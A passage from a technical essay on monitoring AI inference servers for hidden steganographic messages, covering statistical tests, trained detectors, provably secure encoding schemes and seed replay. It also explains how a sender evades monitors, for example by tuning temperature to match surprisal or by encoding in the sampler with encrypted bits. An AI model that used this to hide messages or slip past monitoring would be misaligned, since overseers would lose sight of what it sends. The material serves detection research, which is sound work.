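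For the two-bit code, a quarter of the numbers fall below 0.5 instead of half. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect this gap after about 116 tokens with a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Testing average surprisal takes about 62 tokens at the same false-alarm rate, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also detects changes that don't affect the average. For the sampler that never produces *juice*, the largest gap is 0.125, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs about 460 tokens.

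Guessing the right distortion still helps, because a monitor that already suspects *juice* is missing could stop after 104 tokens without it. The order of the tokens is part of that guess. Sorting them by probability works well for detecting flattened or truncated distributions, because the distortion accumulates at one end of the order. An order based on token IDs would be better for detecting a rule that favors odd IDs.

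### Correlation between positions

Tokens can look ordinary one at a time and still follow a pattern. Because honest values of $u_t$ are independent, the monitor can measure the correlation between values $k$ positions apart:

$$r_k = \frac{12}{n-k}\sum_{t=1}^{n-k}\left(u_t-\tfrac12\right)\left(u_{t+k}-\tfrac12\right), \qquad z_k = r_k\sqrt{n-k}$$

The factor of 12 is there because a uniform number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12.

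If each bit of a random 32-bit message chooses between two balanced groups of tokens, and the message repeats four times over 128 tokens, as in Westphal and colleagues' experiments, then either group is equally likely at each position and the numbers $u_t$ are uniform. But tokens 32 positions apart always come from the same group. If the monitor puts one group before the other when it lays out the probabilities on a line, $u_t$ and $u_{t+32}$ are always in the same half of the line, and their correlation is 0.75. With 96 pairs, $z$ is about 7.3.

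This would work even if the monitor didn't know the message or its length, since it can try every spacing and adjust the threshold for the number of tries. But the monitor needs to know which tokens belong to the same group. If it sorts them by probability instead, the two groups mix and most of the correlation may disappear.

### Tokens that should almost never appear

Another sign of a crude encoding comes from tokens with probabilities of one in thousands or billions. These tokens contribute so little to the average that the other tests barely register them. The monitor can choose a small threshold $\tau$, add up the reference's probability for all tokens below it at each position to get $q_t$, and count the number $N$ of tokens in the text whose probability was below $\tau$:

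$$z_\tau = \frac{\sum_t q_t - N}{\sqrt{\sum_t q_t(1-q_t)}}$$

A positive score means that too few unlikely tokens appeared, and a negative score means too many.

Both problems come from coarse arithmetic. Some hiding methods, including the arithmetic coding family, represent each token's probability as a whole number of slots on a line. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) gives an example with 16 bits, or 65,536 slots, in which a probability of 0.65 becomes 42,599/65,536. This rounding alone is far too small to matter. The divergence is about 0.3 billionths of a bit, so a test would need about 75 billion tokens to detect it.

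The same paper points out that these methods repeatedly narrow their working interval, and that rounding distorts probabilities much more when the interval is small. If only four slots remained, the nearest possible probability to 0.65 would be 3/4. The divergence at that step would be about 0.033 bits, more than when a Huffman code rounds 0.6 to 0.5.

The effect on very unlikely tokens is more extreme. With 12 bits there are 4,096 slots, so a token with a probability of $2^{-32}$, about one in four billion, either gets no slots and can never appear, or gets at least one and appears at least a million times too often.

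**The test on honest and coarse samplers**

Fleshman applied a tail test that Cao, Wang and Hu designed to detect hiding methods that produce too few improbable tokens. Three models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families generated comments on news articles, using two honest samplers and arithmetic coding at three levels of precision. Each honest sample had about 880,000 tokens. The table gives $z_\tau$ for the three models together, and Fleshman counts a large positive or negative score as a detection.

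| Sampler | Below $2^{-16}$ | Below $2^{-24}$ | Below $2^{-32}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, exponential race | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Honest, PyTorch multinomial | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic coding, 32-bit | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic coding, 16-bit | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Arithmetic coding, 12-bit | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

The exponential race is another form of the Gumbel-max trick. The coarse versions of arithmetic coding produced too many unlikely tokens, which suggests that they rounded tiny probabilities up to a whole slot. The original test was meant to detect only missing tokens, and a test limited to that would not have flagged any of the three.

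The score of −385 is very strong evidence of a faulty sampler, though a few hundred tokens below $2^{-32}$ are enough to produce it. Honest sampling would produce fewer than two such tokens in 880,000, and the chance of seeing even one in a 500-token answer would be about one in a thousand.

A shortage is much harder to detect. Fleshman calculates that honest sampling would produce about 74 tokens below $2^{-24}$ in the whole sample, so even if none appeared, $z$ would be only about 8.6. By the same arithmetic, reaching a $z$ of 5 would take about 300,000 sampled tokens, far more than a single answer contains. Below $2^{-32}$, $z$ would be only 1.3 even if the tail were completely missing.

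PyTorch's sampler poses the most awkward problem for a monitor. It is widely used and hides no messages, but its $z$ of 6.4 makes it look more suspicious than 32-bit arithmetic coding, which was hiding them. Fleshman traces the shortage of low-probability tokens to a running total of probabilities that the sampler keeps in 32-bit floating point. Between 0.5 and 1, such numbers are $2^{-24}$ apart, so once the total has passed one half, adding a much smaller probability leaves it unchanged. The token then gets no segment and can never be sampled. A $z$ of 6.4 implies that about 55 of the 74 expected tokens with probabilities below $2^{-24}$ were missing.

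The monitor can avoid this false alarm by calibrating the test on text from the same sampling software the server uses. The mathematical distribution $p$ does not describe an honest sampler accurately enough this far into the tail.

The test for missing tokens is also useless on servers that discard unlikely tokens, because the expected count is zero. On those servers the monitor should count tokens outside the reference's cut-off, which an honest sampler produces only when numerical noise moves a token across the boundary. In another version of the sampling fault that Karvonen and colleagues simulated, one time in 100 Llama 3.1 8B chose evenly among 32 likely tokens instead of two. The average surprisal of the tokens inside the cut-off hardly changed, at 0.51 nats, but the share of tokens outside it rose from about 4 to 91 in 10,000.

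### Combining the tests in a trained detector

The monitor can train a classifier on several statistics instead of choosing one. Fleshman scored every token in each comment with the model that wrote the comment, recording the token's log-probability and rank, the entropy at that position, and the randomized probability integral transform. The classifier's inputs were summaries of these values over the whole comment, counts of unlikely tokens, correlations at spacings of 1 to 12 tokens, and the comment's length. Fleshman trained three types of classifier and tested them only on comments about articles not used in training.

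In the controls, which compared the two honest samplers with each other, the classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.54, so an AUC of 0.54 is no evidence of a hidden message. The classifiers detected comments written with 12-bit arithmetic coding for all three models, with AUCs of up to 0.67. For Fleshman's own distribution-preserving scheme, the AUCs stayed between 0.48 and 0.52.

An AUC of 0.67 means that, given one comment with a hidden message and one without, the detector scores the first higher 67 percent of the time. This is too weak to accuse anyone over a single comment, but a monitor could add up the scores of many comments from the same source. If the scores were independent and normally distributed with equal variance for both kinds of comment, combining about 50 comments would raise the AUC to 0.999. The comments averaged about 147 tokens, so this would take about 7,300 tokens.

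Classifiers that saw only the text, without the model's probabilities, did worse. The best, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model, had AUCs of 0.515 on Gemma (not statistically distinguishable from chance), 0.585 on Llama and 0.570 on Qwen. Of the three smaller text classifiers Fleshman tried, one detected the 12-bit text for Llama, and the other two never did. Each model had only 200 comments with hidden messages, so larger training sets might have helped. Still, the comparison supports running a reference model even when the monitor gets only text from the suspect.

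The tail test gave much clearer results on 12-bit text than the combined detector, but the two are hard to compare because the tail test pooled all the comments into one score, while the detector evaluated each comment separately. I would use the specific tests first to check for known weaknesses, then the combined detector to look for distortions nobody has thought of.

### Comparing several answers to the same prompt

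The tests described so far need only the text the suspect has already written. If the monitor can also send the suspect its own prompts, it can compare the suspect's answers with new answers from the reference. Karvonen and colleagues discuss two such methods, which other groups developed to check whether a paid service is running the model it advertises.

For each prompt, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, by Zhu and colleagues, takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the reference. It scores each answer by the logarithms of its tokens' ranks in the reference's predictions, then finds the position of the service's score among the reference's scores. If the service's answers come from the same distribution as the reference's, each position is equally likely. The test is much like the probability integral transform applied to a whole answer, but it estimates the distribution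 of scores from the sampled reference answers instead of calculating it from a formula. The monitor therefore needs no assumptions about how tokens within an answer depend on each other.

The disadvantage is that this test takes more computation than a surprisal test. The strongest result a single answer can give is to rank above all 100 of the monitor's answers, which happens by chance about one time in 101. Reaching odds of one in a million takes at least three such results in a row, so the monitor has to generate 300 answers. A surprisal test needs only one pass over each of the suspect's answers and generates none.

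Karvonen and colleagues also report Zhu and colleagues' finding that the test could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from uncompressed ones. Yu and colleagues found that 8-bit serving shifted a small Llama model's token distribution by about 0.014 bits per token, so a hidden message that shifted it by a similar amount might also go undetected.

Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, uses no probabilities. It compares two sets of answers using a measure of similarity $k$, such as the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the service and $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the reference, the test estimates

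$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy. It is about zero if answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do.

For a single word in the breakfast example, two honest samples match with a probability of about 0.34. Two samples from the two-bit code, or one sample from each source, match with a probability of 0.25. The result is $0.25 + 0.34 - 0.50 \approx 0.09$. For one token, this equals the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, so very rare tokens contribute almost nothing. A token whose probability rises from nearly zero to 1 in 10,000 adds only about $10^{-8}$. This method would therefore miss most of what the tail test finds.

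This test's main advantage is that it works when the monitor has trusted samples but cannot obtain token probabilities. A monitor that runs its own reference model can compute those probabilities, so it doesn't gain this advantage. As with checks at temperature zero, a careful sender could also recognize the test, in this case from the repeated prompt, and behave honestly.

### Matching the average by changing the temperature

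A sender who knows that the monitor checks average surprisal can adjust another setting to bring it back to normal. Karvonen and colleagues tested this for the case where an operator secretly compresses a model to save money. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B made its text more surprising to the uncompressed reference, so the researchers lowered the sampling temperature to compensate. The average-surprisal detector then did little better than chance.

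The published statistics also show other changes. Surprisal is in nats, and the last column counts tokens that the reference model's cut-off excludes as too unlikely.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Mean surprisal | Standard deviation | 99th percentile | Outside cut-off, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50–0.51 | 0.92–0.93 | 4.22–4.24 | 4–5 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.56 | 0.98 | 4.34 | 92 |
| 4-bit weights, temperature 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 3.86 | 39 |
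| 8-bit cache | 0.53 | 0.95 | 4.27 | 29 |
| 8-bit cache, temperature 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 4.05 | 16 |

The adjusted models scored slightly below the honest average. Karvonen and colleagues do not flag scores below honest levels, and they assign an AUC of 0.5 to a detector that gives such scores, which may partly explain the near-chance result. A two-sided test might have reached a $z$ of 3 with roughly 4,000 to 12,000 tokens. But the operator could defeat that test too by choosing a slightly higher temperature, so it remains true that a single average cannot constrain a sender who has a free setting to adjust.

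The count of tokens outside the cut-off is harder to bring down to the honest level. Lowering the temperature reduced it, but with 4-bit weights it was still about eight times as high. If these tokens occur independently, flagging any 3,000-token text that contains six or more would catch about 97 percent of texts from the adjusted 4-bit model and wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of honest ones. Karvonen and colleagues list the counts but do not appear to have tested them as a detector on their own, or to have tried rank counts or the probability integral transform against the adjusted models. Their seed-based score still detected both adjusted models, but it uses the sampler's random numbers as well as the tokens.

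Someone hiding a message could use the same trick. Suppose a sender uses the two-bit code for half of the words and samples the other half at a temperature of about 0.4, which raises *tea* to 80 percent. The average surprisal is 2.25 bits for the coded words and 1.25 bits for the others, which gives 1.75 bits overall, the same as in honest text. The combined frequencies of the four drinks are also close to normal, at 53, 20, 14 and 14 percent.

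How well this works depends on how the sender mixes the two kinds of word. If the coded words come in blocks of 100, a monitor that calculates $z$ for each block would get scores of about 6 and −6. In ordinary text, a sender might put the code where the reference has many options and lower the temperature elsewhere. The monitor could then separate the two kinds by grouping positions by the reference's entropy. If the sender uses a secret key to mix them at random, the monitor can use only the small difference in overall frequencies, about 0.011 bits per token. Even a test designed for exactly this mixture would need about 1,750 tokens to detect it at a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

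## Why distribution-preserving encoding passes the comparison

The sender who mixed a crude code with a lower temperature still shifted the frequencies of the four drinks by about 0.011 bits per token. A sender who controls the sampler can reduce this shift to zero and still send almost as many bits as the text has entropy. The logits then match the reference's and the tokens have the same distribution as honest ones, so better tests or longer texts would not help the monitor. This result depends on several conditions, and the monitor can gain something when one of them fails.

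### Two definitions of an undetectable message

Cachin (1998) treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Let $C$ be the distribution of honest texts and $S$ the distribution of texts with a hidden message. The smaller the divergence $D(C\,\|\,S)$, the more secure the scheme, and a divergence of zero means perfect security.

This limits every possible detector, because a detector reduces each text to an alarm or no alarm, and processing of this kind can never increase a KL divergence. If the detector has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ and misses a share $\beta$ of the hidden messages, then

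$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \le D(C\,\|\,S)$$

The table shows what the inequality allows a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Divergence over everything the monitor sees | Most hidden messages it can catch |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1% |
| 0.01 bits | 2.7% |
| 0.1 bits | 9.8% |
| 1 bit | 53% |
| 5 bits | 97% |

If the divergence over a whole text is 0 bits, the detector raises the alarm equally often with and without a message. At 0.01 bits, if half of all texts contain messages, no detector can classify more than about 53 percent of texts correctly, compared with 50 percent by guessing. But if the divergence is 0.01 bits per token, it adds up to 1 bit over a 100-token text and 5 bits over a 500-token text, where the inequality no longer limits detection much.

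Cachin's definition puts the honest distribution first. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (Pang and Bai, 2025) reverses the order, which would change the 2.7 percent to 2.4 percent.

In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn define security through a game. The warden can draw as much honest text as it likes. It then chooses some messages and contexts and receives either texts that hide those messages or honest texts of the same length. It has to decide which it received, and its advantage is

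$$\text{Adv} = \big|\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{hidden}] - \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest}]\big|$$

A warden's advantage is the gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. A scheme is secure if every warden with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than any inverse power of the key length as the key gets longer.

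The limit on computing time matters because real keys are short. In the earlier example, a 100-bit message and a 256-bit key determined 1,000 tokens. The encoder can produce at most $2^{356}$ different texts, so it could never produce most honest texts, which makes Cachin's divergence infinite. The scheme can still be secure under Hopper and colleagues' definition, because no real warden can try every key.

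### Why the tests have nothing to find

In the breakfast example, an honest sampler could choose a drink by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives *tea*, tails then heads gives *coffee*, two tails then heads gives *milk*, and three tails gives *juice*. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the same as the model's.

Now suppose the sender encrypts a message using a key made of secret random bits, one for each message bit. The sender flips a message bit if its key bit is 1 and leaves it alone if its key bit is 0. Each encrypted bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the message. If the sampler uses these bits instead of coin flips, *tea* still appears half the time, *coffee* a quarter, and *milk* and *juice* an eighth each. The message and key determine every word, but without the key the words look randomly sampled.

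The general proof has the same form. Let the sampler be any function $g$ that turns the probabilities $p_t$ and some random bits $b_t$ into a token:

$$x_t = g(p_t, b_t)$$

Encrypted bits have the same distribution as fresh random bits and are independent of the text so far, so the next token has distribution $p_t$ whether encrypted or random bits are used to choose it. The first token therefore has the same distribution in both cases, so the context for the second token does too, and by induction so does the whole text. The model computes its logits from the context without using the message or the key, so the joint distribution of the logits and the text is also the same.

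Any test the monitor runs depends only on the text, the logits, and perhaps some randomness of its own, so it must raise the alarm with the same probability whether or not the text hides a message. If a test flags 100 of 10,000 honest texts, it will flag about 100 of 10,000 texts with hidden messages. An alarm is therefore no evidence of a message. If one text in 100 contains a message, so does one in 100 of the flagged texts. The only remaining difference is where the random bits came from, which seed replay is designed to check.

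Encryption is essential here. Suppose the sender skips it and 60 percent of the message bits are zeros, which act as heads. The four drinks then appear 60, 24, 9.6 and 6.4 percent of the time, which diverges from the reference distribution by about 0.045 bits per token. A monitor testing for this specific bias would need about 440 tokens to detect it at a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

Real senders generate their secret bits from a short key with a pseudorandom generator, so the bits appear random only to someone with limited computing power. But any efficient monitor that could recognize the resulting text could also be used to break the generator. To test whether a string of bits was truly random, someone could feed it to the sampler and check whether the monitor flagged the text more often than usual.

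*Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) gives this proof for its own scheme by comparing four programs. The first is the real encoder, and the second replaces its pseudorandom numbers with truly random ones. The third ignores the message, and the fourth is an ordinary sampler. Only the change from the first program to the second relies on the assumption that the detector has limited computing power. The other two changes leave the output distribution exactly the same.

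**Schemes for ordinary probabilities**

Few real token probabilities are powers of one half, but several schemes can still preserve the distribution. Fleshman lists Meteor, Discop and a scheme based on minimum-entropy coupling as provably secure. A coupling of messages and tokens is a joint distribution in which every message is equally likely and the tokens, averaged over all messages, follow the model's distribution. The scheme looks for the coupling with the lowest joint entropy, so that each token gives as much information as possible about the message.

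In the breakfast example, an encoder can send one of four equally likely messages while keeping the four drinks in exactly the right proportions. Two of the messages always give *tea*, one always gives *coffee*, and the last gives *milk* or *juice* with equal probability. Each token carries 1.5 bits of information about the message on average. In the earlier identity, $m$ equals $p$, so $D(m\,\|\,p)$ is zero.

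A cleverer statistical test is very unlikely to catch all such schemes. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and Hopper and colleagues prove that if any such functions exist, so does secure steganography, as long as the honest text has enough entropy. A test that caught every scheme would therefore show that one-way functions don't exist, and much of modern cryptography would be insecure. In a later journal version, they show that the sender needs both one-way functions and a way to sample honest text. Anyone who can run a language model can use it to do this sampling.

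### Conditions the monitor can exploit

**The key**

A monitor that obtains the key, for example from the server's memory, can decode the messages. Key reuse is harder to notice because each text still looks honest on its own. If a sender encrypts the same message twice with the same secret bits after the same prompt, the two answers will be identical. Two honest answers in the breakfast example agree on a word with probability about 0.34, so they would agree on 20 words in a row only about once in two billion pairs.

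To find reused randomness, the monitor has to compare texts with one another, and it must first rule out innocent causes such as a server that stores its answers. The mistake is realistic. Pang and Bai recount that Meteor found reused randomness in an earlier scheme based on arithmetic coding.

**Exact arithmetic**

Coarse rounding produces the surplus of very unlikely tokens described in the previous section, but a careful implementation leaves almost no detectable trace. Fleshman proves that rounding in his scheme changes the chosen token with a probability of at most about five in a trillion. A monitor that watched a million messages of 300 tokens each would gain an advantage of less than 0.2 percentage points from these changes.

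Numerical differences can also prevent the receiver from decoding the message. In Fleshman's tests, arithmetic coding and Discop delivered every message when the receiver repeated the sender's computation on the same type of GPU, but none when the sender used an H100 and the receiver an A6000. Fleshman designed his own scheme to tolerate such differences, and given enough text, it delivered every message between those two GPUs. Mismatched hardware therefore doesn't reliably block a hidden channel.

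**Enough entropy**

Hopper and colleagues assume the sender can divide the text into blocks for which every possible continuation has a probability below one half. In the breakfast example, *tea* is only just too likely for a one-word block, but the most likely pair of words has a probability of only 1/4. If the model gave its top token a probability of 0.95 each time, a block would need at least 14 tokens.

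When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the sender has to wait for a less predictable one or distort the probabilities. Gaure and colleagues chose to wait, but the slight imbalance between their two groups of tokens was still detectable eventually. Their test of average surprisal would produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the tokens were sampled normally. With hidden messages, the p-values became reasonably even only when the sender cut its rate below 0.5 bits per token, less than half the available entropy. In general, if the sender shifts the probabilities by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, detection takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tokens, or about a million for a shift of 0.1 percent.

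The monitor can also limit how much a perfect scheme can send by lowering the temperature. In the breakfast example, lowering it from 1 to 1/2 reduces the entropy from 1.75 to 1.19 bits per token. At temperature zero, the choice of each token is fixed, so it can't carry a hidden message.

The remaining capacity is considerable at ordinary settings. When Llama 3 answered questions in Pang and Bai's 2025 experiments, its text averaged about 0.7 bits of entropy per token. Meteor sent 0.40 bits per token and Pang and Bai's scheme sent 0.66, or about 200 and 330 bits in a 500-token answer. Either is enough for a password, but sending the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take about 195 billion tokens at the higher rate.

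**Natural endings**

A hidden message may run out before the text reaches a natural end. Fleshman points out that Meteor, Discop and arithmetic coding stop when they have sent all the message bits. iMEC, a scheme based on minimum-entropy coupling, stops when the receiver can be confident of the message. The usual security definitions do not cover this problem, because Hopper and colleagues compare text carrying a hidden message with ordinary text of the same length, as do Pang and Bai in their 2026 paper.

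The monitor can check the probability that the reference model assigned to the end-of-text token at the point where the answer stopped. Suppose this was one in a million. Over a 500-token answer, an honest sampler has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of stopping at any position where an ending is that unlikely. The chance that two particular answers both do so is at most 1 in 4 million. The check excludes answers that reached the server's length limit.

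The sender can fix this by continuing with honest text until the model ends it. The number of texts may still help the monitor detect the hidden message. In Fleshman's scheme, 37 of 600 messages needed a second comment. If the sender stops posting as soon as the message is complete, the monitor can gain an advantage of up to about 6 percentage points. A sender that always posts two comments avoids this problem.

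**Timing**

The proof covers the text, but a monitor may also be able to measure how long the server takes to generate it. Hopper and colleagues include timing in their definition of a channel for this reason. On one set of questions, Pang and Bai measured 0.03 seconds per token for ordinary sampling with a Mistral model and 3.8 seconds for iMEC, a difference any user would notice. Their own scheme took the same time as ordinary sampling. Fleshman's sampler ran within 3 to 4 percent of normal speed, with another 6 to 7 percent for checking whether the message was complete. Changes in server load could easily hide delays this small.

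**The right cover distribution**

Text that carries a hidden message matches the distribution of the model and settings the sender actually uses. If the server is supposed to run different weights or a different temperature, the monitor can detect the difference with the earlier tests. This would reveal the unauthorized configuration but not the message, since an operator who hides nothing would set off the same alarm with the same configuration. If the monitor's own reference is wrong, the error triggers alarms equally often whether or not the text carries a message.

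Hopper and colleagues also assume that the sender can draw perfect samples of honest text and resample from the same point. They call this assumption the weakest part of their constructions, because a person can't do this and a real warden would exploit that. A hijacked server already has the approved model and can rerun it at will, so it can meet this condition much more easily.

### When the model itself makes the choice

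The proof requires the hidden choice to happen after the model has computed its logits, the scores it assigns to possible next tokens. This is the most important condition for a monitor that receives the logits. If the model does the encoding during the forward pass, which computes the logits, it can preserve the average distribution of the text perfectly and the monitor may still detect the encoding from the logits.

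In the earlier example, a model that put all its probability on the required drink left the frequencies of the four drinks unchanged, but its logits diverged from the reference by an average of 1.75 bits per token.

Over ten tokens this adds up to about 17.5 bits. In Yu and colleagues' measurements, numerical noise between two programs with the same weights added up to about 0.012 bits over ten tokens.

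This is consistent with the security definitions, because Hopper and colleagues' warden sees the text and can sample honest text for comparison, but never sees the probabilities from which the suspect drew each token. If the warden could see them, a scheme in the sampler would remain secure because it leaves those probabilities unchanged, while a scheme in the model would fail even if its text was identical. A claim that an encoding is "provably undetectable" therefore has to specify what the detector can observe.

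It is less clear how well a model could learn such an encoding. Of the trained models described earlier, Gu and colleagues' student models probably came closest to learning one, though they had more trouble with the less distorting watermarks. The provably secure schemes discussed here all work in the sampler, so their success in the experiments below is not evidence about a model that encodes messages in its own forward pass.

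### What the detection experiments found

Pang and Bai's 2025 paper compares six provably secure schemes on three language models and two sets of prompts. For each combination, they trained a detector based on the BERT language model to distinguish text containing hidden messages from ordinary samples, using only the text. The 36 F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hidden-message texts caught, range from 49.7 to 55.2 percent and average about 52. In their 2026 paper, the same detector scored about 50 to 55 percent for Mistral and Qwen2.

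A detector can score slightly above 50 percent without detecting anything. With equal numbers of hidden and honest texts, a detector that flagged half of them at random would have an F1 of 50 percent, and one that flagged everything would have 67 percent. Flagging 62 percent at random would match the highest score in the 2025 comparison. The test sets also had only around 400 texts each, so even a useless detector's accuracy would vary by about 2.5 percentage points by chance.

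The scores for iMEC averaged 53.6 percent, the highest of the six schemes, and its text used a wider variety of word pairs than ordinary samples in all six comparisons. This may be because its texts were shorter, since iMEC stops when the receiver can decode the message and a short text has less room to repeat itself. If so, the detector may have picked up a difference in endings. Pang and Bai do not test this, and differences in the sampled answers could also explain part of the pattern.

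The larger problem is that the comparison had no positive control, a scheme with a known flaw that the detector should catch. Without one, a score near chance could mean either that the text was clean or that the detector was weak. Fleshman's results suggest that the detector may well have been weak, because his best text-only classifier barely detected a deliberately coarse version of arithmetic coding.

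Fleshman did use a positive control, coarse arithmetic coding, and compared 2,000 hidden comments from each of three models with equal numbers of honest ones. The detectors that used the model's probabilities caught the coarse coding, but their AUCs on his own scheme were 0.48 to 0.52, no better than for two honest samplers compared with each other. The test for very unlikely tokens also caught the coarse coding, but his scheme's $z$-scores were 0.3, 1.6 and −0.2 at the three thresholds. Because the same methods caught the coarse coding, these null results are more informative than ones obtained without a positive control.

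These results don't rule out small defects in the encoding. With 2,000 comments of each kind, chance alone moves an AUC by about 0.01, so the experiment could easily miss a true AUC of 0.52. If the detector's scores were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.52 would correspond to about 0.004 bits of evidence per comment. A monitor would then need around 5,500 comments from the same sender to reach a false-alarm rate of one in a million, but a busy server could produce that many in a day.

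Fleshman similarly says that no finite set of tests can rule out every detector; only the proof can. The experiments check whether the software does what the proof assumes, and they can reveal mistakes that the mathematics doesn't cover. Proofs can also contain mistakes. Hopper and colleagues' full paper corrects a small error in one of the constructions from the conference version.

An experiment can also miss a leak if it leaves out the data that would reveal it. Fleshman's detectors examined only the first comment posted on each article, so they could not have detected that some messages needed a second comment.

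## Replaying the sampler's seed

A distribution-preserving message passes the earlier tests because every token in it is as likely as an honest one. If the monitor has the sampler's seed, it can apply a stricter test by checking whether each token is the one the sampler had to choose with that seed.

Suppose the seed produces the random number 0.8 in the breakfast example. A sampler that lays the probabilities end to end must then return *milk*. If the server returned *tea*, the word would pass a token-likelihood test because its probability is 1/2, but replay would show that it is the wrong word. A tampered sampler that ignored the random numbers and chose the four drinks in the right proportions would return the correct drink 34 percent of the time. It would get ten words in a row right about once in 43,000 attempts.

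Hiding a message requires entropy, and honest text has almost none once the seed is fixed. The remaining entropy comes from numerical noise, which sometimes changes the selected token when two candidates are nearly tied. The monitor therefore needs a score that distinguishes near ties from clearly wrong choices.

### Replaying Gumbel-max sampling

Karvonen and colleagues developed a score called Token-DiFR, where DiFR stands for "divergence from reference". The monitor runs the reference model over the logged text as before, then uses the seed to regenerate the random noise that the sampler added to each token. With logits $\ell_i$, noise $g_i$ and temperature $T$, the score of the server's token $x$ is

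$$\text{score}(x) = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_x + T g_x)$$

The first term is the highest total at that position, and the second is the total for the token the server returned. The table shows the calculation for one step at temperature 1.

| | *tea* | *coffee* | *milk* | *juice* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise from the seed | 0.10 | 1.20 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.49 | 1.89 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
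| Score if the server returned this token | 0.40 | 0 | 2.19 | 1.39 |

*Coffee* has the highest total, so an honest sampler returns it and gets a score of zero. *Tea* is the most likely drink, but its total is 0.40 lower, which is a wide margin if numerical noise moves the logits by only a few hundredths. If the gap were 0.01, rounding could reasonably explain an output of *tea*. A token that the reference's cut-off excludes gets an infinite score, which Karvonen and colleagues replace with a fixed maximum so that a few such tokens do not dominate the average.

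At temperature 1, if the server chooses a token without regard to the recorded noise, the token's expected score is its surprisal in nats. Replacing the logits with log-probabilities shifts all the totals equally and leaves the score unchanged. Gumbel noise averages about 0.577, so the chosen token's total averages 0.577 plus its log-probability. The highest total averages 0.577 because the probabilities sum to 1. Subtracting the chosen token's average total from the highest total's average leaves the negative log-probability, which is the surprisal.

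Over many tokens, the average score of a distribution-preserving message thus equals the entropy of the text, which is 1.21 nats per word in the breakfast example. The positions with the most room for a message also give the monitor the most evidence.

### The fixed-seed likelihood

Rinberg and colleagues convert the same comparison into a probability, which they call the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. It is the chance that the sampler would return this token, given the recorded seed and benign numerical noise.

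To estimate it, the monitor assumes that the noise in each logit follows a normal distribution. In the table, *tea* trails *coffee* by 0.40. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 per logit, *tea* overtakes *coffee* about once in a trillion tries. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it does so about 8 percent of the time. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the assumed standard deviation, the monitor should set that value using honest traffic.

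For inverse-transform sampling, the seed gives one random number $u$ per token. If the server's token occupies the segment from $a$ to $b$, the monitor treats $u$ as slightly uncertain and calculates how much of that uncertainty falls inside the segment:

$$\text{likelihood} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b-u}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-u}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the noise. Suppose $u$ is 0.745 and $\sigma$ is 0.01. *Coffee* occupies the segment from 0.5 to 0.75, so its likelihood is 69 percent. *Milk*, which starts at 0.75, has a likelihood of 31 percent. The likelihood of *tea* is close to zero, although the reference model assigns it half of the probability.

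With inverse-transform sampling, the tokens that could easily have been sampled instead are a token's neighbors on the line rather than the other likely tokens, so the monitor must order the vocabulary as the server does. Both research groups ran their experiments with Gumbel-max sampling, and there is less evidence about how well inverse-transform sampling works in practice.

**Keeping the random numbers in step**

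The monitor also has to use the right random number at each position. Rinberg and colleagues note that some serving programs, including Ollama, skip the random draw when the cut-off leaves only one token. If the replay draws a number there anyway, every later position gets the wrong number, and an honest server looks as if it had used a different seed. Deriving each number from the seed and the token's position avoids this.

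Speculative decoding complicates the replay further. A small model drafts several tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the server record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement for a rejected one, or an extra token drawn after all the drafts passed. The monitor would then run both models and replay the rule for the recorded case. Neither Karvonen's group nor Rinberg's tested this. Rinberg and colleagues warn that some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give a tampered server more tokens to choose from.

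For samplers too complicated for a formula, Karvonen and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the logits, running the sampler about 1,000 times with the same seed, and counting how often it produces the server's token.

### The wrong-seed experiment

Karvonen and colleagues tested replay by generating text with one seed and checking it against another. Text generated with the wrong seed hides no message, but to the monitor it looks the same as text that hides one with a distribution-preserving method. In both cases the tokens follow the model's probabilities but were not sampled with the recorded random numbers. The experiment therefore tests replay on text that passes every token-likelihood test.

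They used three models, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Their tables list between about 380,000 and 810,000 tokens per configuration, fewer than the million they describe. The table compares average surprisal, which does not use the seed, with the two seed-based measures. Surprisal and Token-DiFR scores are in nats per token. The table gives a range where the honest setups differed.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
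|---|---|---|---|
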